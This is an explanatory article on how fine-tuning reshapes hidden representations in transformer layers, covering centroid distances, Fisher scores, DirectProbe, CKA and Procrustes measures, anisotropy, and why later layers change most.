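# How fine-tuning changes the geometry of representations in later layers

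## Hidden representations, classes and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general dataset. Developers fine-tune language models to sort text into categories, answer questions in a fixed format, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. The training changes the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. A large model has billions of weights, and few of them mean much on their own, so researchers often study the network's hidden representations instead. A hidden representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the network computes for an input at a given stage of processing. Each vector is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the vectors for many inputs form a cloud of points. The geometry of the representations is the arrangement of these points, including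 which ones lie close together, how far apart the groups are and where the points are densest. Fine-tuning changes this arrangement, usually most in the layers near the output.

### From a question to an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a test with four-option questions on 57 subjects. A prompt in this style might contain the question "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", list the options as A (oxygen), B (nitrogen), C (argon) and D (carbon dioxide), and end with "Answer:". The model has to produce one letter.

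*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. The closing colon therefore starts from the same vector whatever the question was.

Each layer then adds to these vectors twice. Its attention part computes, for every position in the text, a weighted mixture of information from the positions open to it, and adds the result to the vector there. Its feed-forward part takes each vector separately, passes it through two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, and adds that result as well. For position $i$ and layer $l$:

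$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{attention}_i^{l} + \mathrm{feedforward}_i^{l}$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vector after layer 20 is the starting vector plus the contributions of the first 20 layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is a typical one of moderate size, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The later layers are roughly the half nearest the output, or about layers 17 to 32 in this model.

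After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Each token in the vocabulary has its own unembedding vector, which is the same length as the hidden representation. The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by the token's unembedding vector, number by number, and adds up the products to get the logit, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If A, B, C and D receive logits of 2, 4, 1 and 1, and we ignore all other tokens, their probabilities are about 11, 81, 4 and 4 per cent, so B is the most probable answer.

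There is some geometry in this last step already. Write $x$ for the final vector and $u_A$ and $u_B$ for the unembedding vectors of the two letters. B scores higher than A exactly when

$$x \cdot (u_B - u_A) > 0$$

The points where A and B score equally form a flat surface that divides the space in two, and the choice between A and B depends only on which side $x$ is on. The distance from $x$ to the surface doesn't affect the choice, nor does the distance from $x$ to the vectors of other questions with the answer B. A model could therefore answer every question correctly with its B points scattered widely across their side. If researchers find tight groups and wide gaps, those need further explanation.

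### Which vector researchers read

An eighty-token prompt has eighty vectors at every layer, so anyone who wants one point per question has to choose among them. The choice depends on how attention works in the model.

GPT, Llama and Mistral models are decoders, which generate text from left to right. Their attention is causal, meaning that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the example, the vector at the word "gas" cannot contain anything about the four options, because they come later. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and its final vector determines the next token. For this reason, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) analyze the last token's vector in MMLU prompts in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. When all the prompts end in the same colon, their last-token vectors also start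 out identical, so any differences at a later layer come from attention to the earlier text.

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), which appeared in 2018, is an encoder. It produces a vector for every token of a finished text and does not normally write text. Its attention runs in both directions, so each word's vector can reflect the whole sentence. In pretraining, BERT learns to fill in words hidden from it. Researchers who study a property of single words, such as part of speech, read each word's vector. When a word consists of several tokens, Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, average the tokens' vectors. For a task about the relation between two words, they join the two words' vectors end to end.

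The vector for [CLS], a special token at the start of every BERT input, can represent a whole sentence. During pretraining, BERT uses the final [CLS] vector to judge whether one passage really follows another. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that this vector therefore tends to carry information about the whole sequence. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes [CLS] as a bottleneck that leaves out useful information in other tokens and in intermediate layers. Similarly, measuring only the last token of a decoder may miss changes that fine-tuning makes at earlier positions.

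### Classes, centroids and density peaks

A class is a set of inputs that share a label. People assign the labels, and they can label the same inputs in more than one way. MMLU questions form four classes when labeled by correct answer letter and 57 when labeled by subject. Whether a layer separates the classes therefore depends on the choice of labels.

A class centroid is the mean of the class's hidden representations at one layer. Jurafsky and Martin use such means to distinguish the senses of a word. They average the vectors of "bank" in sentences about money, do the same for sentences about rivers, and assign a new occurrence to the sense whose mean vector points in the most similar direction. Within-class spread is how far a class's representations lie from their centroid. Researchers measure it with several formulas, such as the average distance.

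A two-dimensional example shows how these quantities differ. Class A has ten points in a tight cluster around (1, 1) and ten more around (1, 5). Class B has twenty points in a single cluster around (6, 3). The centroid of A is at (1, 3), halfway between its two clusters, where there are no points. The centroid of B is at (6, 3), so the centroids are 5 units apart. The points of A lie about 2 units from their centroid, and those of B lie much closer to theirs.

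The picture shows two classes but three density peaks, which are regions where representations lie closer together than in the surrounding space. Statisticians call the peaks of a distribution its modes, and a distribution with several modes is multimodal. The word has this meaning in the study of representation geometry, although in machine learning it often describes models that combine text with images.

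If all of B moves right to (9, 3), the distance between the centroids grows from 5 to 8 units, while the spreads and the three peaks stay the same. If B instead stays in place and the two patches of A merge at (1, 3), the centroids do not move, but the spread of A shrinks and the three peaks become two. If the patches of A stay apart and B moves to (1, 3), between them, the two centroids coincide. The distance between the centroids would then suggest that the classes are indistinguishable, although no point of A lies near a point of B. Fine-tuning can cause any of these changes or several at once, so a single number seldom describes what happened.

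"Cluster" is the loosest of the terms. It means a group of points that belong together by some rule, and the rule varies between papers. Doimo and colleagues use "clusters", "density peaks" and "probability modes" interchangeably. Their method finds peaks from the positions of the points, without using labels, so a cluster may contain several classes. Zhou and Srikumar use the labels to form clusters that each contain points of only one class. The outlines of these clusters, like elastic bands stretched around the points, must not overlap. In the original picture, the density rule finds two clusters in class A, while the label rule allows one, since a band around all of A does not touch B. If B lay between the two patches of A, the band would enclose B, and A would need two clusters under either rule. Two papers can therefore report different numbers of clusters for the same points without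 contradicting each other.

Real hidden representations have far too many dimensions to plot directly, so published pictures show them projected onto two dimensions. A projection can separate neighbouring points or place distant points close together. Centroid, spread and density peak are defined in any number of dimensions, so researchers can compute them in the original space.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

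Methods of fine-tuning differ in which weights they change, in how the network gives its answer, and in what the training rewards.

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and allows all of them to change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory and storage, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition. Where the pretrained network multiplies a vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted network computes

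$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ share a short side, whose length is the rank $r$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 16.8 million weights. With $r = 8$, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted network at first behaves exactly like the original. Hu and colleagues expected this small addition to be enough because they hypothesized that the weight change needed for a new task also has a low rank. They adapted only the attention matrices in their experiments, whereas *BaLoRA* (2026) describes LoRA as adding a pair of small matrices to every linear layer.

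LoRA changes hidden representations even though it keeps the original weights fixed. For almost every input $x$, the added term $BAx$ shifts the output of the adapted weight matrix. These shifts span at most $r$ dimensions. Later layers transform the shifted vectors nonlinearly, so the resulting changes in their representations can span more than $r$ dimensions.

The second difference is that pretrained BERT has no output for "positive review" or "negative review". To get one, developers add a classification head, a new matrix with one column per class, and train it on labelled examples. The model takes the dot product of the final [CLS] vector and each column, and softmax turns the results into class probabilities.

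The columns play the same role as a decoder's unembedding vectors, but they are new, added for fine-tuning. Training may also update all the pretrained layers or, as Jurafsky and Martin say is common, only the last few. If training updates only the head, the boundaries between classes move but the hidden representations do not. If it also updates the last few layers, the representations in earlier layers still cannot change, whatever the task.

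A decoder doesn't need a new output head to answer multiple-choice questions. An answer letter such as "B" is already a token with an unembedding vector, so developers can continue next-token training on prompts that end with the right letter. Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned their models this way on MMLU questions, using LoRA.

Most of the research concerns three training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses examples of the desired output and raises the probability that the model gives to each of their tokens. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without training a separate model to score them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, which are scored, and training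 makes high-scoring answers more likely, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Any of these objectives can be used with full fine-tuning or with LoRA.

### The questions at issue

Researchers first want to know where in the network the representations change. A large change near the output might mean that fine-tuning leaves most of the earlier processing intact and mainly alters how the model turns it into an answer. But each layer feeds into the next, so a small change in an early layer can produce a large one later. The layer whose representations change most is therefore not necessarily the one where the important weights changed.

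If fine-tuning moves every point by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between points stay the same. Fine-tuning may also move class centroids apart, contract classes, or split one broad distribution into several peaks, and these changes need not occur together.

The hardest question is whether these changes in geometry explain a model's behaviour. Wider gaps between classes might help a model correctly handle inputs that were not in its training data, or they might be a by-product of training that happens to accompany good results. Similarly, safety training may separate harmful and harmless requests inside a model without that separation causing the model to refuse. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to test the model on new inputs, or alter the representations directly and see whether its answers change.

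## Measuring distance, separation and change

Studies of fine-tuning measure how classes lie relative to each other within a single model, such as the distance between harmful and harmless requests at layer 30. They also measure how much a layer differs between two models, usually the same network before and after fine-tuning. A large change by one measure doesn't imply a large change by the other. If fine-tuning rotates the whole cloud of points, every vector changes but the distances between classes stay the same. If two small neighbouring classes move apart inside a large cloud, the gap between them may double while the cloud as a whole barely changes.

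### Distances between centroids

Write $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the centroids of two classes at one layer. The simplest measure of separation is the distance between them:

$$d(A,B) = \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|$$

The distance between class centroids has no fixed scale, because vectors are longer in some layers and models than in others. A distance of 10 is large if the points of each class lie within 1 unit of their centroid, but negligible if they scatter over 50 units.

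The Fisher score corrects for this by dividing the distance by the within-class spreads. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, use the form

$$F = \frac{\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|}{\sigma_A + \sigma_B}$$

where $\sigma_A$ is the average distance from a point of class A to the centroid of A. The classical version in statistics uses squared distances and variances, so scores from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match. Three arrangements of the same two classes show how the score behaves:

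| Arrangement | Centroid distance | Spread of each class | Fisher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Every vector three times as long | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Centroids further apart, classes tighter | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

Tripling every vector triples the distance, but the classes overlap as much as before, so the score stays at 1. In the last row, the distance grows by only 50%, but the score triples because the classes have also contracted.

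The distance between class centroids and the Fisher score can move in opposite directions. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned WildGuard, a model that detects harmful requests, on 2,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. The distance between its harmful and harmless centroids in the last layer fell from 11.03 to 7.94, while the Fisher score rose from 0.97 to 1.01. Dividing each distance by its score gives the sum of the two classes' spreads, which fell from about 11.4 to 7.9. The score rose because this sum shrank by a slightly larger proportion than the distance did.

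Some papers report the cosine between centroids instead, which compares their directions:

$$\cos(\mu_A, \mu_B) = \frac{\mu_A \cdot \mu_B}{\|\mu_A\|\,\|\mu_B\|}$$

The cosine between two centroids is 1 if they point the same way from the origin, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It depends on the position of the origin but not on the lengths of the vectors. Centroids at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, which suggests that the classes are nearly identical. If the classes are equal in size, the mean of all the points is (10, 0). Subtracting this mean moves the centroids to (0, 1) and (0, −1) and changes their cosine to −1. Two classes of equal size always have a cosine of −1 after centring, so centred cosines are informative only for three or more classes, as in tests for neural collapse.

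All these measures fail when one class lies between two halves of another. Suppose half of class A lies at 0 on a line and half at 10, while all of class B lies at 5. The centroid distance and the Fisher score are both 0, yet a rule with two thresholds, at 2.5 and 7.5, classifies every point correctly.

### Gaps between clusters: DirectProbe

A common alternative is to train a classifier, known as a probe, on the hidden representations and report its accuracy. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, object that the result then depends on the classifier as well as on the representation. On one task, labelling the meanings of prepositions, the accuracy of the same classifier varied by as much as 8 per cent between training runs. Their method, DirectProbe, groups the labelled points directly and measures the gaps between the groups. It works from the bottom up:

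1. Treat every point as a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measuring between their centroids.
3. Merge them, unless the convex hull of the merged cluster (the smallest convex region that contains its points) would overlap a cluster with another label. In that case, set the pair aside and try the next closest.
4. Stop when no pair can merge.

To check for overlap between clusters $C$ and $C'$, the program searches for a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that

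$$w \cdot x + b \ge 1 \text{ for all } x \text{ in } C, \qquad w \cdot x + b \le -1 \text{ for all } x \text{ in } C'$$

If the clusters exist, a flat surface separates them and their hulls do not overlap. In the example on the line, DirectProbe returns three clusters for two labels, because a hull around both halves of A would contain B.

When there is exactly one cluster per label, a flat surface can separate any two labels. A higher count means the method had to split at least one label, but it doesn't measure how serious the problem is. Zhou and Srikumar tested five pretrained representations on a part-of-speech task with 17 labels. Four of them gave 17 clusters. RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT trained on more text, gave 1,487, even though a linear classifier could fit 99.97 per cent of its training points. Presumably, a few stray points can block many mergers. They kept even tiny clusters,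 although they note that one could discard these as noise. The merging procedure also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible number of clusters.

To measure the distance between two clusters, DirectProbe trains a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary and leaves the widest possible gap. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point on either side, and the distance between the hulls is twice the margin. In the notation above, the SVM finds the shortest $w$ that satisfies the inequalities, and the gap is $2/\|w\|$ wide. On the line, B is 5 units from each half of A, which describes their separation far better than a centroid distance of 0. But the gap depends only on the points of the two clusters that face each other, so one outlier can halve it while the rest of the class stays in place. Like the centroid distance, the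 gap also depends on scale, so it triples if every vector triples in length.

In their study of fine-tuned BERT, Zhou and Srikumar use these gaps to compare two representations of the same data. With $n$ labels there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 17 labels give 136 distances for each representation. They compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances and call it spatial similarity. The measure requires one cluster per label in both representations.

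Correlation is a weak form of similarity. If the distances between three labels change from 1, 2 and 3 to 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is 1, even though the largest distance was three times the smallest and the distances are now nearly equal. High spatial similarity therefore means that labels that were relatively far apart have remained so, and it can occur even when separation increases greatly.

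### Comparing a layer before and after

A fine-tuned network starts from the weights of the original, so the simplest comparison is to subtract the old vector from the new one for each input and average the lengths of the differences. Hossain and colleagues use a version of this, called drift, that counts only movement along selected directions. Average displacement includes all movement, even when every vector shifts by the same amount in the same direction and their arrangement stays the same. Researchers mostly use CKA or Procrustes distance to find out whether the arrangement has changed.

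Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per input, containing a layer's vectors before fine-tuning, and let $Y$ contain the vectors for the same inputs afterwards. Subtract the mean from every column, so that both clouds are centred on zero. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, is then

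$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. There is an equivalent recipe that is easier to picture, which *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes. For each model, take the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives a square table of similarities. Then write each table out as one long vector and compute the cosine between the two vectors. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if the two clouds have no linear relation.

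CKA stays the same if the whole cloud of vectors shifts, rotates, reflects or changes size. This helps when comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates have no shared meaning, but it can hide changes that matter in fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning reflected every final vector across the flat surface that divides answer A from answer B, and left the unembedding vectors unchanged, all the answers would switch but CKA between the old and new vectors would still be 1.

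CKA also responds weakly to small changes. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that if the table of similarities changes by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its size, CKA falls by at most $2\varepsilon^2$. When *AttnDiff* compared attention patterns in Llama-2-7B and a model made by merging it with others, the table differed by 5.6 per cent, but CKA was still 0.9992. A CKA of 0.99 is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it appears. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), for example, counts a layer as affected by a prompt when CKA falls below 0.95, which by the bound in *AttnDiff* requires the table to change by at least 16 per cent.

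Procrustes distance is more literal. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, centres both matrices, divides each by its own norm so that they have the same overall size, and rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible. The distance is what remains:

$$\Delta_P = \min_R \|X - YR\|_F$$

Here $R$ can be any rotation or reflection, so the distance ignores the same things as CKA and would also fail to detect reflected answers. The distance is 0 if the clouds have the same shape and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, if they are unrelated. CKA squares the strength of the match in each direction before adding, so it gives much more weight to the directions with the most variation than this distance does.

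Suppose a cloud has 90 per cent of its variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over ten others, and fine-tuning leaves the main direction alone but replaces the content of the other ten with something unrelated. CKA is then 0.999, which suggests almost no change, while Procrustes distance is 0.45, almost a third of its maximum. If the ten minor directions contained the information that separates the classes, CKA would barely reflect the only change of interest.

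### How easily CKA can move

CKA can also fall dramatically when little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the points stay in place and the rest all move together in one direction. Let $S$ be the points that stay, $\rho$ their share of the total (at most half), and $\bar{x}_S$ their centroid. As the others move further and further away, CKA between the old and new clouds approaches

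$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is the participation ratio, an estimate of the number of dimensions in which the original cloud really varies.

The middle factor matters most for fine-tuning. If the two groups overlapped at the start, the centroid of $S$ was close to the overall mean, so the factor is near zero and CKA falls sharply as the groups separate. If the groups were already compact and far apart, CKA stays high. Moving a class the same distance can therefore produce very different CKA values, depending on where the class began.

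Davari and colleagues tested CKA with 20,000 random points in two cubes of 1,000 dimensions, just far enough apart not to touch. When they moved one cube away from the other, the points within each cube kept their relative positions and the cubes remained separate, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11. They then moved one class of images in the last hidden layer of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still labelled more than 90 per cent of the images correctly. Moving a single image out of 10,000 had a similar effect, but only when they moved it very far.

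In another experiment, they trained the network to reach chosen CKA values between its layers while preserving its outputs. Accuracy fell from 85.9 per cent to 85.5 per cent when they raised the similarity of all layers, and to 85.4 per cent when they lowered it. They also shaped the chart of CKA values into a carrot and a Christmas tree, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the one manipulated network they examined more closely, training had moved some points of a single class far from all the others.

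The paper says that these transformations may never arise in many applications, but training on labels might produce one of them by moving a class away from the others. A low CKA after fine-tuning could mean that the layer has reorganised all its inputs, or only that one group has moved. The paper recommends using several measures together, and Billa reports both CKA and Procrustes distance for this reason.

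### When a few directions dominate

Hidden representations are typically anisotropic, meaning they don't spread equally in every direction as an isotropic distribution would. A few directions usually contain much of the variation, and the mean of the points may lie far from the origin.

Anisotropy distorts the measures of class separation too. The centroids at (10, 1) and (10, −1) had a cosine of 0.98 only because they shared a large component unrelated to the classes. Spread along irrelevant directions also lowers the Fisher score. Suppose two centroids are 2 units apart along one axis, and the points of each class vary by only 0.1 along that axis but by 10 along another. The score is about 2/20, or 0.1, as if the classes overlapped heavily, even though a flat surface separates them perfectly.

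Early work on fine-tuning asked whether it helps by making representations more isotropic. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, tested BERT and RoBERTa on rating how similar two sentences are. They avoided the average cosine as a measure of isotropy, because it can be zero for an uneven distribution. Points stretched equally far both ways along a single axis have cosines that cancel out. Instead they computed, for each principal direction $u$ of the word vectors $w_i$,

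$$F(u) = \sum_i e^{u \cdot w_i}$$

and divided the smallest value of $F$ by the largest. The ratio is close to 1 for an isotropic cloud. For BERT it rose from 0.000011 to 0.0041 with fine-tuning, and for RoBERTa from 0.0000025 to 0.00033. Both models became more isotropic by a factor of over a hundred and remained extremely anisotropic. The exponential magnifies long vectors, so part of such a change may come from vector length rather than shape.

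They scored each model on the task by the rank correlation, multiplied by 100, between human ratings of sentence pairs and the cosines between the sentences' averaged word vectors. For pretrained BERT, subtracting the mean vector raised the score from 54.1 to 59.7, and removing the dominant directions as well raised it to 69.2. The dominant directions had therefore obscured information that the pretrained vectors already contained. After fine-tuning, BERT scored 84.4. Subtracting the mean made little difference (84.9), and removing the dominant directions lowered the score to 82.1.

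Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that fine-tuning concentrates information about the task in the dominant directions. Removing about a dozen of these directions lowered the score by about two points, a small drop for such a strong claim. But removing the 700 weakest of the 768 directions lowered it only to 82.9, so the dozen strong directions mattered roughly as much as the 700 weak ones. If this holds more widely, the standard remedy of deleting the top directions before measuring is safe for a pretrained model, but in a fine-tuned model it may remove the change one wants to measure.

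Fine-tuning does not always affect isotropy in the same way. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) used the same kind of ratio and found that isotropy fell on every dataset after BERT had learned to classify user requests. A possible reason for the difference is that Rajaee and Pilehvar trained their models on cosine similarity, which directly rewards useful cosines, while the intent study used ordinary supervised classification.

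### Pictures in two dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA), one of the two methods behind most published plots of hidden representations, draws the points along the two directions in which they vary most. In an anisotropic cloud, these directions may be unrelated to the classes, so clearly separated classes can overlap in the plot. PCA can also suggest movement that did not occur. Running it separately on each model gives different axes before and after fine-tuning, so a class may seem to have moved when only the axes have changed.

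The other method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours and gives little weight to long distances. Cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters in a t-SNE plot are therefore weak evidence about the original space. The plot also depends on a setting for the number of neighbours and often on a random starting arrangement, and some settings produce clumps from pure noise.

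Plots can suggest what to measure. Davari and colleagues noticed the displaced points in a PCA plot of their manipulated network, and their theory had already predicted this displacement. Zhou and Srikumar used PCA to draw the paths of three centroids during fine-tuning, but their evidence that the labels had moved apart came from distances computed in all 768 dimensions.

### Few inputs, many dimensions

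In the full space, chance alone can produce geometric patterns that look meaningful when there are far fewer inputs than dimensions. A layer of BERT-base has 768 dimensions, and layers of larger models have several thousand, but some studies use only a few dozen inputs.

Separability is the plainest case. Up to 769 points in 768 dimensions, unless they happen to line up in some special way, can be split by a flat surface under any labelling whatever. DirectProbe would find one cluster per label even if someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The Fisher score has a similar floor. If both classes come from the same distribution, and it extends evenly in many dimensions, the score should be 0, but the centroids of two small samples differ by accident. The expected score is about

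$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n_A} + \tfrac{1}{n_B}}$$

for $n_A$ and $n_B$ inputs. Hossain and colleagues had 38 different harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, which gives about 0.14. WildGuard's scores near 1 are well above that, but with so few prompts the rise from 0.97 to 1.01 is best read as no change.

Some measures for comparing models are unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that when representations have more dimensions than there are inputs, such a measure gives almost every pair of representations the same similarity score, because these transformations can turn almost any set of points into any other. CKA avoids this problem because stretching some directions more than others changes its score.

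Even so, ordinary CKA is too high in small samples. In a space of many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. The table of similarities then has large entries only on its diagonal, where each input meets itself, and two such tables look alike even if the data are unrelated. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. When both sets have $n$ inputs and $d$ dimensions, it simplifies to

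$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d+n+1}$$

Hossain and colleagues computed CKA on 64 inputs, and WildGuard's representations have 4,096 dimensions. At those sizes, two unrelated sets of random vectors would score 0.98. With 10,000 inputs they would still score 0.29. Real representations vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, so unrelated ones would score lower than random vectors, by an amount that can't be calculated from the formula. This is presumably how fine-tuned WildGuard could have a CKA of only 0.83 with the original.

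Murphy and colleagues recommend using a debiased version of CKA, which averages zero for unrelated data, and recomputing the score after shuffling the inputs in one of the two sets. When they compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings, ordinary CKA hardly changed when they shuffled the recordings, so most of the apparent similarity had nothing to do with what the images showed. Debiased CKA correctly fell to zero after the same shuffling.

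CKA can also understate similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can lower their CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models stabilized at about 10,000 images, although a stable value can still be biased.

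Procrustes distance can be distorted in the same way, because a rotation can fit one small set of nearly perpendicular vectors closely onto another. Billa's study of how change varies with depth used 290 inputs, fewer than the number of dimensions in BERT-base, so its absolute values deserve some caution. Comparisons between layers of one model are safer because every layer has the same inputs and number of dimensions, though the number of directions in which the points vary substantially can still differ between layers.

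## Why later layers change most

Researchers first measured this pattern in BERT. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT-base on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), marking the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage (SQuAD), and identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically (dependency parsing). At each layer, they computed the cosine between every pair of vectors for 5,000 tokens, first in the original model and then in the fine-tuned one, and correlated the two sets of cosines.

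The layers nearest the input hardly changed on any task, but the depth at which change began varied a good deal. After training on MNLI, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5, so more than half of its layers changed. These results are for ordinary Wikipedia sentences. On text like their training data, the MNLI and SQuAD models' representations changed considerably more, although still mainly in the top layers.

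Merchant and colleagues also tested which layers had to change. They froze the lower layers, working upwards from the input, and fine-tuned the rest. MNLI accuracy held up until they froze the last two layers too. SQuAD performance fell once three or fewer layers were left to fine-tune, and parsing performance fell with even fewer layers frozen. They also tried removing the top layers before fine-tuning, and found that three layers were enough for nearly full performance on MNLI, and five on SQuAD. BERT can therefore learn MNLI in its first three layers, yet when all twelve are available, most of the change is in the later ones.

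How much the later layers change also varies by task. *SliceFine* (2025), which introduces a method that trains only small slices of the weight matrices, reports that models trained to recognise paraphrases kept a high CKA with the original model even in the final layer. Models trained to judge sentiment or grammaticality drifted further in the upper layers as the slices grew.

### Two blocks of layers in ALBERT

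Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, compared the layers of fine-tuned models with each other and with those of the pretrained originals. They fine-tuned three relatives of BERT (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve tasks and computed CKA on the vector that feeds the classification head. In a 24-layer ALBERT, roughly the first 10 layers resembled each other, as did the last 14, but there was little similarity between the two blocks. The early block still resembled the pretrained model, while the late block didn't resemble any of the pretrained layers. RoBERTa showed the same two blocks on nearly every task, often more sharply, but ELECTRA mostly did not. Phang and colleagues suggest this may be because ELECTRA is pretrained differently, by learning to spot replaced words.

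If a dozen layers hold much the same representation, most of them may be doing little. Phang and colleagues tested this by connecting the classification head directly to an earlier layer. Without its top four layers, and with no further training, RoBERTa scored 95.5 instead of 96.1 on classifying Yelp reviews. Those four layers differed greatly from the pretrained ones, but they contributed almost nothing and mostly passed on a change from lower layers.

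The pattern also holds in much larger decoders. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares the published base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2, an open family of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo2-32B, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64 and then fell to about 0.94, which is a larger change than it looks. The mean of the vectors moved by less than 1 unit in most layers and by more than 12 near the output. Part of that jump may come from scale, since the vectors in both versions are much longer near the output.

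### Task-specific features or larger updates

A common explanation is that early layers compute things that almost any task needs, such as word identity and grammar, while late layers prepare the particular output. A new task needs new outputs, so the late layers have to change. A test by Zhao and colleagues, which applied the model's output step to the vectors of intermediate layers, gives this some support. In OLMo2-32B, next-token predictions were right less than 5 per cent of the time through the first 50 layers, but accuracy on MMLU text climbed above 60 per cent within the last 14. However, the output step is fitted to the final layer, so poor predictions from layer 30 don't prove that the information is missing there, as it may only be in another form.

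The rival explanation is that later layers change most because they are closest to the output, regardless of what they compute. Training measures the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to find how each weight affected it. The resulting numbers, called gradients, can shrink on the way, which would give layers near the output larger updates whatever the task. Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that such vanishing gradients might account for most of their pattern. But vanishing gradients can't easily account for the differences between tasks, because layer 5 is equally far from the output in all three.

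Whether gradients shrink towards the input depends on the design of the network. Transformers contain normalization steps, which rescale each vector to a standard size. In a Post-LN model, such as BERT, these steps come after each addition to the residual stream. In a Pre-LN model, such as GPT-2, they come before the attention and feed-forward parts and don't rescale the residual stream itself. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) shows that in untrained models, gradients grow towards the output with Post-LN but are almost level across layers with Pre-LN. *NormFormer* (2021) and *Mix-LN* (2024) report that the early layers of Pre-LN models get the larger gradients. These measurements come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning, but they make it doubtful that later layers get larger gradients in every transformer.

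The optimizer also weakens the link between the size of a layer's gradients and the size of its updates. Adam and its variant AdamW, which most of this research uses, divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so a layer with gradients ten times larger does not get updates ten times larger. Its weights may still change more over a whole run if its gradients keep pointing the same way.

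Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning OLMo2-13B moved the attention weights by about 0.05 in the early layers and by more than 0.10 in the last one. Layers whose weights moved more also had vectors that turned further from their original directions, with a correlation of −0.79 between weight change and cosine similarity. They tentatively attribute this to weakening gradients. But any two quantities that rise towards the output will correlate across layers, so the correlation can't show that the weight changes caused the larger turns in later layers.

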